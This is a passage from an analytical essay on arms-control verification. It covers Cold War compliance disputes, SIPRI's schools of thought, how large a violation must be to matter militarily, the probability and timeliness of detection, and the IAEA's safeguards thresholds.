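A seventh case, which the executive branch called a probable violation, looked worse. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty had abolished, and the United States learned for the first time that the Soviet Union had supplied 72 of them to three allies. The administration concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith. But the Senate committee noted that American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned. The Soviet silence could therefore have been deceit or part of a mutual avoidance of an awkward subject.

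A government that pursues every small breach will also accuse some countries that have complied. In 1987 American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the agreed limit on the size of underground nuclear tests, and Reagan charged a "likely" violation. American analysts estimated the size of explosions from seismic signals, but their correction for the difference in geology between the Soviet and American test sites was much too small, so Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. After Americans took measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, the first President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on testing in 1987, believed that politics had shaped the original finding, because the charge relieved pressure on the United States to join Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

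### Three schools

SIPRI sorted American attitudes into three schools, using a scheme from a 1983 article by the analyst G. C. Buchan. The substantive school cared about military effect. It accepted the double bind because it assumed that both sides already had so many weapons that only an effort too large to hide could upset the balance. It therefore demanded fairly little of monitoring. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violations in January 1984, Gerard Smith responded as a member of this school would, saying that the alleged violations had no substantial military significance.

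The legalistic school saw a treaty as a contract and treated compliance with its minor clauses as a measure of good faith. This standard requires monitors to watch more things more closely, which produces more false alarms and more work for analysts, and tries the patience of politicians who have to keep the treaty in force. SIPRI accused the school of applying contract law selectively, since courts presume that a party has kept a contract until somebody proves otherwise, while many legalists presumed that Moscow would cheat.

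The metaphysical school started from that presumption. Its members could suspect that even strict compliance was meant to distract from cheating elsewhere. SIPRI illustrated this attitude with a "theorem" from Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI pointed out that this is true by definition, so no evidence could count for or against it. Similar reasoning had appeared in the late 1950s, when Democratic politicians accused President Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union take a huge lead in long-range missiles. By one historian's account, Maxwell Taylor and John Kennedy took the lack of evidence of a large Soviet deployment as a sign that one was imminent.

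SIPRI placed the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations between the substantive and legalistic schools, and Reagan's between the legalistic and the metaphysical. SIPRI itself favoured the substantive school, and few of those it called metaphysical would have chosen the name, but the schools do disagree about the burden of proof. The substantive and legalistic schools both ask monitors for evidence of a violation, though they differ on how small a violation counts, while the metaphysical school asks monitors to prove that there is none.

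### Why nobody can prove that there is no violation

Finding one illegal missile proves a breach, but to prove that none exists, inspectors would have to search every possible location at once, because missiles can be moved during a search. No government would allow such a search, and few could afford one.

Sampling can leave a government's view of the other side's honesty almost unchanged. SIPRI describes a scheme in which one side moves an agreed number of missile launchers among a much larger number of shelters and opens some shelters at random for the other side's satellites. Suppose the treaty allows 100 launchers among 1,000 shelters and a cheater has 120. The owner opens 50 shelters, and five contain launchers. An honest owner would produce this result about 19 per cent of the time and the cheater about 17 per cent, so it is only weak evidence of honesty. A government that began 90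 per cent sure of the other side's honesty would end 91 per cent sure. One that began 90 per cent sure of cheating would still be 89 per cent sure, and both could say that the result was consistent with their view.

Opening all 1,000 shelters would show how many launchers were inside, but it would also show an enemy where to aim, defeating the purpose of the shelters. It would not reveal launchers kept elsewhere, such as in a forest or a warehouse. Inspections under the INF Treaty had the same limit. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under American inspection, which is excellent evidence about the missiles it had declared but not about whether it had declared them all. That became the main question when the treaty reached the Senate.

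### Nitze's formula and Baker's addition

In January 1988, Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina challenged the Soviet Union's declaration of 650 medium-range missiles, saying that classified estimates from the Defense Intelligence Agency allowed for up to 300 more. Nitze, by then Reagan's leading adviser on arms control, replied that the Soviet figures were on the whole within the range of American estimates. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that no verification regime could guarantee that there were no hidden missiles, but that the treaty ensured the Soviet Union could keep a militarily significant secret force "only at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability" (Belcher, 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, The Washington Times).

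Nitze had argued in his December speech that a hidden missile is useful only if its owner can test it, train troops to fire it and maintain bases for it, and that the United States could detect all of those activities. Missiles kept in a warehouse would become less reliable every year, he reasoned, and Soviet commanders would know it. This is a better argument than the claim that large-scale cheating is easy to see, because it explains why even a large hidden stock might not amount to a large force. But it assumes that Soviet planners needed the missiles to last, and three hundred hidden missiles might have worked well enough in the first year.

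Nitze considered verification effective if the United States would discover any militarily significant breach early enough for a response that would "deny the other side the benefit of the violation", a definition Hafemeister quotes from a Senate report on START. On 1 February Nitze told the committee that he had high, though not perfect, confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States getting some indication of it. Secretary of State George Shultz also conceded that 100 per cent verification did not exist.

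Brown could have accepted Nitze's definition. It has the same size threshold and the same requirement to detect violations in time to respond, and it includes nothing about small violations or ambiguity. Its clause about denying the violator the benefit makes the purpose of a response clearer. A protest or even a new weapons programme might count as a response, but it would meet Nitze's test only if it cancelled the violator's gain.

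In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker testified for START. He repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations", even when these posed no immediate danger to the United States. A marginal violation is a real breach too small to change the military balance. Baker's wording does not require the United States to detect each one, but detecting just one is not enough, because one breach is not a pattern. In the previous section, five violations with a 30 per cent chance of detection each gave an 83 per cent chance of detecting at least one. The chance of detecting at least two is only 47 per cent, again assuming that the detections are independent, but it rises to 85 per cent with ten violations. Baker's criterion is therefore hard to meet for a few scattered breaches and much easier to meet for the persistent small cheating that worried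 critics of SALT.

### Whether the change of word changed anything

SIPRI concluded in 1985 that "effective" was little more than a semantic and symbolic way for the administration to set itself apart from its predecessors. Woolf, who takes later treaties into account, finds that the "adequate" and "effective" standards looked quite similar in practice, particularly when officials were testifying for a treaty. Nitze's testimony supports this finding.

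Paula DeSutter, the State Department's assistant secretary for verification from 2002 to 2009, argues for a different distinction from the one Reagan's officials had drawn. DeSutter (2010), in *Verification and the New START Treaty*, separates two questions that the word "verifiable" tends to run together. The first is how verifiable the treaty is, which depends on how clearly it states its limits, how well and how soon the United States could detect a breach, and what the other side could do to prevent detection. Verifiability is a matter of degree, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 1982 that specialists therefore avoided the word and spoke of levels of confidence, from high to very low. The second question is whether that degree of verification is effective given who the other party is and what is at stake. For example, an agreement with Britain needs less checking than the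 same agreement with North Korea.

DeSutter's second question predates the term "effective verification". In 1976 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published a list of factors for deciding when verification was *adequate*, and most of them match hers. SIPRI reproduces the list.

| Adequate verification, 1976 | Effective verification, DeSutter |
|---|---|
| Friendship or hostility between the states | The other party's record of compliance |
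| The risk posed by possible violations | The risks of noncompliance |
| How easy or difficult it is to respond | How difficult it is to respond and deny the violator the benefits |
| The political benefits of the treaty | The treaty's limits on American freedom of action |

Only the last row differs much. The 1976 list includes what the United States might gain from the treaty, while DeSutter's includes what it gives up, especially if the other side is cheating undetected and preparing a breakout. So SIPRI was right that the new word did not create a new problem. But DeSutter's separation is still useful because the two questions can have different answers, as they did in 1992.

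That September the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) that American intelligence would have less than high confidence in monitoring several things, including mobile missiles held in reserve and the number of warheads on some missiles. Some of these gaps came from American choices. Negotiators had given up continuous monitoring of Soviet rocket-motor factories, which would have made secret mobile missiles easier to find, in return for concessions on the B-1 and B-2 bombers. The administration still called the treaty effectively verifiable, in large part because it thought Russia was neither able nor inclined to cheat.

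The committee accepted this, but said that the same gaps would cause much more concern if the Soviet Union were still united, aggressive and militarily effective. It also warned that countries sometimes violate treaties for reasons that have little to do with rational military planning, which is a reason to keep Baker's criterion even when large-scale cheating looks pointless. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, five months after signing START, the treaty's limits became no easier to monitor, but its verification became more effective because the other party had changed.

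## What makes a violation militarily significant

Every official version of the American standard refers to violations that matter militarily, but none says how large such a violation must be. Officials who warned about cheating often left out the size too. When NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating troop cuts in Central Europe, one American official called the proposed inspection posts a farce because the Soviet Union could fly in soldiers dressed as civilians on its airline, Aeroflot. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the institute's 1985 book on verification, pointed out that the official never mentioned how many tens of thousands of disguised soldiers it would take to upset the balance. Without such a number, a government cannot judge whether its monitoring is good enough.

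### From a violation to a number

To find how large a violation must be to matter militarily, analysts first choose a measure of the balance, such as warheads, missiles that would survive an attack, tonnes of chemical agent or, for a test ban, the yield of an explosion. They then model the forces with and without the violation and look for the size at which the outcome changes.

How significant a violation appears can depend largely on what it is compared with. The 72 SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied to its allies equalled about 4 per cent of the 1,846 missiles it destroyed under the INF Treaty, but 30 per cent of the 239 SS-23s among them. In 1992 the Senate asked the President to compare the military significance of such breaches with that of Soviet acts of compliance. Hafemeister harshly criticized the reply. Its INF section had four pages on violations and a fifth of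 a page on the comparison, which consisted essentially of one sentence saying that the treaty had strengthened Western security. He thought the reply should have reported that the Soviet Union gave up 3,154 warheads and the United States 856, and should have estimated what those warheads could have done to allied targets.

In its report on START, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used an exchange model, which calculates how many weapons a country would have left after a nuclear attack. It ran the model with and without Soviet violations.

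A much simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a model works. Suppose a country has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos and 2,000 warheads on submarines that an attacker cannot find. Each attacking warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker that keeps to the treaty has 2,000 warheads and fires two at each silo, so 90 silo missiles survive (1,000 × 0.3²). With the submarines, the country has 2,090 warheads left.

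American strategists in the early 1980s worried about a violation in which the Soviet Union would hide 500 multiple-warhead missiles in ordinary-looking buildings. If each missile carried six warheads, the Soviet Union would have 3,000 more warheads and could fire five at each silo. Only about two silo missiles would survive. Compared with the same attack without the violation, that is 97 per cent fewer surviving silo missiles, but 4 per cent fewer surviving warheads in total.

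The threshold depends on how many survivors are enough. If the country needs 500 warheads to retaliate, no number of hidden missiles aimed at silos will matter, because the 2,000 warheads on submarines are out of reach. Hidden missiles can matter if it insists on keeping 50 silo missiles, perhaps because only those are accurate enough to hit military targets. Each extra warhead, sent as a third shot at some silo, lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.063, so about 635 extra warheads would reduce it from 90 to 50. Carrying them would take 106 hidden missiles, close to the 100 that two defenders of SALT II thought the Soviet Union might be able to conceal.

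SIPRI doubted that such scenarios were useful even as rough guides, because they rest on simplified assumptions and leave out politics. It particularly objected to the scenario of 500 hidden missiles, in which the Soviet Union would have to assemble missiles 25 to 30 metres long in scattered sheds, with their warheads, crews and command system, without anyone finding out. Its leaders would then have to risk their country on the assumption that the United States would not retaliate with its remaining weapons. This is a good argument that nobody would try it, but it does not help to set the threshold. It also assumes that the surviving American weapons would frighten Soviet leaders, which was the point in dispute.

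### What the balance is for

Gerard Smith, who negotiated SALT I, believed that the main purpose of strategic nuclear weapons was to deter the other side from using its own. On this view, usually called assured destruction, a state is safe if it can absorb any attack and still destroy the attacker. A rival gains nothing from having far more weapons, since using them would lead to its own destruction and everyone knows its threats are empty. The state can therefore tolerate even a substantial shift in the balance. On the same view, monitors should focus on violations that expose submarines or build a working missile defence, because a handful of these would matter more than hundreds of extra warheads.

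R. Perry, in a 1977 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American military, argued that imbalances could be "as useful for deterrence and coercion as for war fighting". The reasoning was that an American president who had lost the country's missile silos would have mainly submarine missiles left, which at that time were suited to hitting cities but not hardened military targets. Firing them would invite the destruction of American cities in return, so the president might give in. Soviet leaders could foresee this and press harder in a crisis without firing anything, and American leaders could foresee it too and concede earlier.

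In 1979 Paul Nitze, who opposed SALT II and later advised Reagan, used this argument against the treaty's supporters. He told the Senate that if nothing beyond a minimum deterrent is significant, then none of SALT II's own limits are significant either, and the treaty might guarantee Soviet superiority while leaving the United States its minimum deterrent. His objection is hard to answer, because anyone who says that 100 hidden missiles would make no difference has to explain why a ceiling of 2,250 missile launchers and bombers does.

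One possible answer is that limits have other benefits. SIPRI attributed most of the benefit of arms control to lower tension and a lower risk of war, which nobody can measure in warheads. Limits also let each side plan its forces without assuming the worst about the other's. If those are the benefits, a violation does harm by making the violator's forces unpredictable again, and it can do that well before it threatens the other side's ability to retaliate. A supporter of assured destruction who defends treaties in this way therefore has a reason to care about fairly small cheating.

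The argument that small leads give states leverage has a weakness. SIPRI noticed that states rarely tried openly to exploit a small lead of their own. They showed their belief in small advantages through alarm about the other side's. If small leads brought much power, one would expect governments to use them more often. But alarm alone can give the other side leverage, because a government that thinks it has fallen behind may behave as if it has.

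Neither doctrine can be proved, since the nuclear war that would test them never happened, and people's views on verification tended to follow their views on doctrine. SIPRI's *Conclusion* to the book called arguments about verification surrogates for deeper disagreements about doctrine. It still held that military significance was the only standard that could keep a verification system working, since judgments of political significance change with each administration. The military standard is an improvement, but it doesn't settle the argument, because it needs agreement about which changes in the balance matter. SIPRI admitted that no such agreement existed, either between the two governments or within the United States.

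### A tolerance for fissile material

In 1984, Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi of Princeton University proposed a numerical standard for verifying a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that make nuclear explosions possible. According to SIPRI, the ban would count as adequately verifiable under their proposal if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production of more than 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years.

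This allows a cheater 1 per cent a year, which came to about 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or 1 tonne of plutonium. The proposal specifies a measure, an amount and a period, which are all the parts of a usable threshold. It also deals with gradual cheating, because the limit applies to the total over ten years.

SIPRI calculated that 1 per cent of the stockpile would make at least 1,000 weapons, which is probably too high. That estimate implies 6.5 kilograms of uranium or 1 kilogram of plutonium per weapon, whereas international nuclear inspectors assume about 25 and 8 kilograms for a first bomb. Experienced designers need less, but the United States had about 23,000 warheads at the time, 1 per cent of which is 230. A few hundred weapons a year is more likely. Even at that rate, a cheater could make a few thousand in ten years without exceeding the tolerance.

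The tolerance is easy to defend on military grounds. A cheater would have to run secret plants for a decade to add a tenth to an arsenal that was already enormous, and each addition matters less as the total grows. Even then, it would have only the explosive. SIPRI stressed that the cheater must still turn it into weapons, find missiles or aircraft to carry them and work them into its military plans, all in secret. If another treaty limits missiles and bombers, many of the extra warheads would have no missile or aircraft to carry them.

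A threshold of a thousand bombs a year is close to hopeless politically, as Harold Brown's remark about the front page implied. Most violations embarrass a government only when somebody finds them, but this threshold would embarrass it as soon as the president explained the treaty, before anyone had cheated. Lowering the number to "a few hundred" would not have helped much.

The scheme for opening randomly chosen missile shelters, also from 1984, drew the same distinction between political and military significance. Under that scheme, even one extra ICBM would matter politically, while its military importance would depend on how many missiles each side already had. SIPRI noted that a system built to find only militarily significant numbers would miss a single extra missile, which then could not cause political trouble. In practice, though, monitoring turns up many small and ambiguous findings,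 and leaders have to decide how much to make of them.

### Two hundred hidden warheads

Von Hippel and Levi added that verification might become harder after deep cuts in stockpiles. The table shows the effect of one side hiding 200 warheads while the other keeps exactly to the limit, under START (6,000 warheads), New START (1,550) and a hypothetical treaty allowing 100. The last column assumes that the cheater fires all its hidden warheads first, that each of the other side's warheads sits at its own known location, and that each shot has the same 70 per cent chance of success as before.

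| Ceiling | Cheater's total | Hidden warheads as a share of the ceiling | Honest side's warheads left after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 6,200 | 3% | 5,860 |
| 1,550 | 1,750 | 13% | 1,410 |
| 100 | 300 | 200% | 9 |

With a treaty limit of 6,000 warheads, the violation is almost negligible under either doctrine. With a limit of 1,550, an advocate of assured destruction could still ignore it, but someone who thinks extra warheads give leverage might not. With a limit of 100, the cheater could nearly disarm the other side with its extra warheads and still have its 100 legal ones.

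If a violation becomes significant at 10 per cent of the ceiling, as in the fissile material proposal, the threshold falls from 600 warheads under START to 155 and then 10 under the two lower ceilings. Warheads are among the hardest weapons to find, and monitors who could reliably detect 200 hidden ones, but not fewer, would be adequate only for START.

Better monitoring is one way to make up the difference, and the other is to choose forces that hidden warheads cannot hit. A country with its 100 warheads on submarines at sea would lose none of them in the attack above, and could still retaliate against a cheater that had 300. This would satisfy someone who cares only about retaliation, but not someone who thinks that having three times as many warheads brings political power.

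Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, drew a graph in 1961 in which the acceptable uncertainty falls and the amount of inspection rises as the number of permitted weapons falls over time. Ten secret weapons would be 0.2 per cent of a force of 5,000 but 20 per cent of a force of 50. Many people accepted this reasoning, including the international disarmament commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme in the early 1980s.

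SIPRI thought the graph misleading. It argued that if inspection needs to rise as arsenals shrink, demands for inspection should have eased as arsenals grew after 1961, but they had become stricter. The graph also counts weapons but does not account for their accuracy or survivability. SIPRI's main objection was that Wiesner held distrust constant. It argued that states that were really disarming would come to trust one another more, or disarmament would stop early, so the need for inspection might stay level or even fall.

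Later treaties partly support both views. The first deep cuts, in the INF Treaty and START, brought far more inspection than SALT had, as Wiesner would have expected. But the Moscow Treaty that followed had no verification at all, and New START then set a lower ceiling than START with simpler inspections, mostly because relations between Washington and Moscow had improved. SIPRI's objection therefore seems right about how much inspection governments ask for. It does not change the figures in the table, and none of these treaties came near 100 warheads, where the figures are most alarming. Trust built during disarmament would also be misplaced if the other side had hidden warheads at the start.

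The Rush-Bagot agreement, in force since 1818, is the longest-lived example of an arms control agreement sustained by trust. It limited the United States and Britain, which then ruled Canada, to one small ship with a single cannon on each of the Great Lakes. Both sides broke it repeatedly, and people at the time considered many of the violations militarily significant. According to SIPRI, there was a rumoured American proposal in the early 1960s to put nuclear missiles on the lakes. The agreement survived because neither country any longer expected the other to attack, so the violations did not add to any threat.

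### One tonne of chemical agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, allows its members no chemical weapons. A violation therefore can't be expressed as a share of a permitted force, so any threshold for military significance has to be an amount. In April 1997 the US Senate argued over whether that amount should be one tonne.

The one-metric-ton figure appeared in a 1997 resolution from Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Under its Condition 33, the United States could not join the convention until the President certified high confidence that it would detect, within a year, the illicit production or storage of one metric ton of chemical agent. An earlier resolution, which the committee had approved in 1996 over Helms's opposition, contained no figure. Its text, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, required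 the President to certify, within 90 days after joining, that American intelligence and the convention's inspections were together sufficient for "effective verification".

A senator who favoured the convention called this a "killer condition", because no president could ever make that certification. The speech, in the Congressional Record (1997), the official transcript of debates in Congress, cited several amounts for comparison:

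- Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other in the 1980s without changing the course of their war.
- Studies for the Defense Department had found that it would take several hundred to a thousand tons to seriously disrupt American military supply lines in a war.
- The American stockpile, which the United States had already promised to destroy, was about 30,000 tons.

Even at ten tons a month, one ton would last three days. American and Soviet negotiators had also once suggested that each country keep 500 tons for at least eight years while they waited to see who joined the convention, so both governments apparently thought a useful reserve would be hundreds of tons.

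The dispute was almost entirely about how much agent mattered. Supporters conceded that a determined country could probably hide a small programme, and they did not claim that the United States could find one tonne. Opponents had good evidence for the same conclusion. In a speech in the same day's Congressional Record (1997), Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona quoted a 1993 intelligence estimate which found that the ability to monitor compliance was "severely limited", and that a country could use the delays the convention permits to protect a small secret programme from inspectors. James Woolsey, a former Director of Central Intelligence, had declined to state high confidence in detecting violations, according to a hearing transcript published by the Federation of American Scientists, *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

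General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that the militarily significant quantity of a chemical agent was "totally scenario dependent" and difficult to specify. It depended on the objective, the weather, the terrain, the number of troops, the type of agent and how well the other side could protect itself. He added that an army also needs munitions to put the agent in, facilities to handle it and trained soldiers, all of which intelligence agencies might notice. Richard Perle, a former Reagan official who opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, had agreed that possessing the chemicals did not amount to a military capability. Nitze had made the same argument about missiles in a warehouse.

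Shalikashvili's answer rules out one tonne as a general threshold, but it also weakens his own side's case. Supporters said they had high confidence of detecting cheating where it mattered most, a claim that is hard to check if nobody can say how much is significant. Their better argument was that an army preparing to fight with chemical weapons would reveal itself through its training and equipment, whatever the tonnage.

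That argument does not cover terrorism. Shalikashvili allowed that a single ton might have a real political impact, especially in an attack on unprotected people, and terrorists need neither artillery shells nor trained battalions. One tonne is a defensible threshold for attacks on a crowded city but a poor one for attacks on an army with gas masks. But monitoring cannot reliably detect so small an amount with or without a treaty, so requiring it to do so amounts to rejecting the treaty. Supporters replied, much as Brown had over SALT II, that without the convention the same production would not be a violation at all. Dick Cheney, a former defense secretary, rejected that comparison too, because he thought some provisions, especially an obligation to share chemical technology with countries like Iran, could make the convention worse than no treaty. The administration denied that any such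 obligation existed.

The two sides also used different versions of the old standard. In the Congressional Record (1996), a supporter kept the usual words "militarily significant". Senator Larry Craig of Idaho, who praised Helms's condition in 1997, spoke only of detecting "a breach" in time. Craig's version sets no minimum size, so even a one-tonne threshold is more lenient.

On 24 April 1997 the Senate struck out condition 33 and approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

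## Detecting a violation in time

Besides its one-tonne threshold, Jesse Helms's condition on the Chemical Weapons Convention required high confidence of detection within a year. The usual phrase "detect in time" combines the probability of detection with its speed, and a monitoring system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, inspectors who open every shed once a decade will find whatever is inside, but possibly years too late.

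### The chance of picking an illegal missile

Probability is easiest to calculate when inspectors check a random sample of declared weapons. Suppose a country has N missiles at its declared bases, V of them break the treaty (perhaps by carrying too many warheads), and inspectors choose n at random to examine. The chance that they find at least one illegal missile is

1 − C(N − V, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only legal missiles.

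Suppose a country has 100 missiles, ten of them illegal, and inspectors examine ten chosen at random. The first is legal with probability 90/100. If it is, the next is legal with probability 89/99, and so on down to 81/91 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a probability of 0.33 that all ten are legal, so the inspectors find at least one illegal missile about 67 per cent of the time.

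| Illegal missiles among 100 | Chance of detection, 10 inspections | Chance of detection, 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | over 99% |

Harold Brown's double bind depended on the smallest violation that the other side would reliably detect, and the size of that violation depends on what "reliably" means. With ten inspections, the formula puts the chance of detection above 50 per cent once there are seven illegal missiles, but above 90 per cent only once there are 20. A government's claim that it can detect a violation of a given size therefore means little without the probability of detection.

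A stated probability of detection should also give the period it covers. If inspectors draw a fresh sample of ten every year and the same ten illegal missiles stay in place, the chance of finding at least one rises from 67 per cent in the first year to 89 per cent by the end of the second and 96 per cent by the end of the third.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every illegal missile they examine. If they recognise only 80 per cent, the chance of detection falls from 67 per cent to 58 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the owner cannot swap missiles once the inspectors have chosen which ones to examine, and that the illegal missiles are at the declared bases.

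### When the alarm is wrong

Monitoring also raises alarms about innocent activity. How much an alarm proves depends on how common violations are among the things that monitors check.

Suppose inspectors check 10,000 sites, and 1 per cent of them hide a violation. Their methods flag 90 per cent of the sites with a violation and 2 per cent of the sites without one. They will flag 90 of the 100 sites with violations and 198 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 288 alarms, or about 31 per cent, will be correct.

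A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the monitors caught every violation, an alarm would be right only 34 per cent of the time, because almost all the sites are compliant and a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Halving the false alarms would raise the figure to 48 per cent. Adding a second check with the same accuracy would raise it to 95 per cent for sites that both checks flagged.

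But the second check must not share the errors of the first. More seismic readings, for instance, would have repeated the American overestimate of the yields of Soviet nuclear tests, because analysts would have applied the same wrong correction for geology.

The 1 per cent in the example is an assumption about the other side. A government that assumed half the sites were breaking the treaty would be 98 per cent sure of a violation after a single alarm. Two officials with the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether it proves a violation. This helps to explain why the suspicious "metaphysical" school of the 1980s found so much more Soviet cheating than its opponents did.

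### Ninety per cent or thirty

For an underground nuclear test ban, physicists can calculate the probability that a network of seismographs would detect an explosion of a given size. SIPRI noted that a government that wants assurance might demand a probability of 90 per cent, while one that wants only to deter cheating might settle for 30 per cent. SIPRI thought that the required probability could not be calculated objectively, because it depends on how hostile the parties are and on the consequences of a successful or failed violation.

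The two figures differ because the verifier and the would-be cheat have different decisions to make. By the earlier comparison of gain and loss, a 30 per cent chance of discovery deters the cheat if the loss from exposure is more than about 2.3 times the gain from success. That is plausible for a government that cares about its reputation or fears sanctions. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations research institute UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC, notes that a violator can never be sure that it will escape notice, or for how long.

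When a verifier finds no violation, how far its suspicion should fall depends on how likely it was to detect one. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the other side is cheating. If a system with a 90 per cent chance of detection finds nothing, the suspicion falls to about 1 per cent. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, it falls only to about 7 per cent. The weaker system may still deter the other side well, but the verifier can be reassured by this only if it already believes that the other side fears being caught.

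Some governments will accept the consequences of exposure. UNIDIR and VERTIC concede that verification can do little to deter them, so they stress detecting preparations early. Against such a government, a 30 per cent chance of detection is a poor defence, and a 90 per cent chance is useful only if detection comes soon enough.

### How soon is soon enough

Let T be the time from the start of a violation until it gives the violator a usable advantage. The other side is in time only if

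time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to respond < T

Detection here means the first sign that something is wrong. Confirmation rules out a false alarm, and decision covers leaders' debate over what to do. The response is complete only when it has cancelled the violator's advantage, as Paul Nitze's definition required. Warning time is T minus the time to detect, and confirmation, decision and response must all fit within it.

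A new strategic missile takes ten years or more to develop, by the Mershon Center's estimate, which gives the other side a lot of time to detect it and respond. Suppose that flight tests give the first sign at the end of the sixth year, analysts need a year to rule out an innocent explanation, and leaders need another to agree. That leaves two years, which might be enough to put existing weapons in safer places but is far too little to develop a new missile from the beginning. Whether the detection came "in time" depends on what the other side already has ready to respond with.

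A government can save time by acting before it has confirmed the evidence, as the Mershon Center paper recommended, but it will then act on more false alarms. In the earlier example, a government that acted on the first alarm would be wrong about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent if it waited for the second check. If that check takes a year, the government can wait for it when the prohibited programme would take ten years, but not when it would take three months.

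Breakout from existing stocks is the harder case because the violator has already done the slow work, often legally. A country with spare missiles in storage, or with nuclear material close to weapons grade, may need only months or weeks, and it may not try to hide the move. Even perfect monitoring, which would cut the time to detect to zero, cannot lengthen T. If T is three months, and confirming the violation takes one month and deciding what to do takes two, the other side has no time left to respond. A treaty can lengthen T by limiting the stocks themselves, so that a violator has more work left to do.

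### The numbers in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most complete numerical version of the standard. It inspects nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, most of them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Its agreements with these countries aim at the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, and at deterring diversion through the risk of early detection.

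*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that the agreements did not define these terms. An advisory group spent several years assigning numbers to four of them: the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It submitted its figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the agency has used most of them since.

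The IAEA's current safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This amount includes unavoidable losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table also gives the timeliness goals, which are target times for detection, from the glossary's 2001 edition as quoted by Cochran.

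| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure chemical compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

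Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The times get longer down the table because the materials need more processing. Used fuel needs chemical separation, and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

The threshold of roughly one bomb is far stricter than any that officials used for the superpowers. This makes sense because two hundred hidden warheads hardly alter the balance between arsenals of 6,000, while a first bomb changes the position of a country that had none.

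To decide how many items to check, inspectors use an approximation to the sampling formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of items, β is the chance the agency will accept of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items someone would have to empty to get a significant quantity. The usual target probabilities of detection are 20, 50 and 90 per cent, which the agency calls low, medium and high.

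If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a thief needs at least four of them to collect 8 kilograms. Inspectors then have to check 11 containers for a 20 per cent chance of catching the theft, 32 for 50 per cent and 88 for 90 per cent. The 90 per cent target therefore takes eight times as many checks as the 20 per cent target.

A careful thief would take a little from many containers, or a little every week. The agency has separate inspection goals for abrupt diversion, which takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, which accumulates it in small amounts. Protracted diversion is hard to catch in plants that process material in bulk, because no measurement is exact. Cochran gives the example of a plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. The fuel contains about 800 kilograms of plutonium, and the plant's accounts typically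 fail to balance by 0.5 to 1 per cent, which is 4 to 8 kilograms. That error could hide the theft of up to one bomb's worth a year. At a commercial plant ten times larger, it could hide that much in a month or two. Cameras and seals might still reveal a theft that the accounts do not.

### Whether the numbers are too lax

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. The group's own estimates support him in the case of a skilled designer, who might need only 1 kilogram of plutonium for a one-kiloton bomb. A country with little experience that wanted 20 kilotons would need about 6 kilograms, not far below the agency's 8. The agency's figure is reasonable for the crude first bomb it was meant to prevent, but too high for a country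 with access to better designs. Cutting it to 1 kilogram would make inspections more expensive, because a thief would need to empty only one of the 200 containers, and inspectors would have to check 180 to have a 90 per cent chance of noticing.

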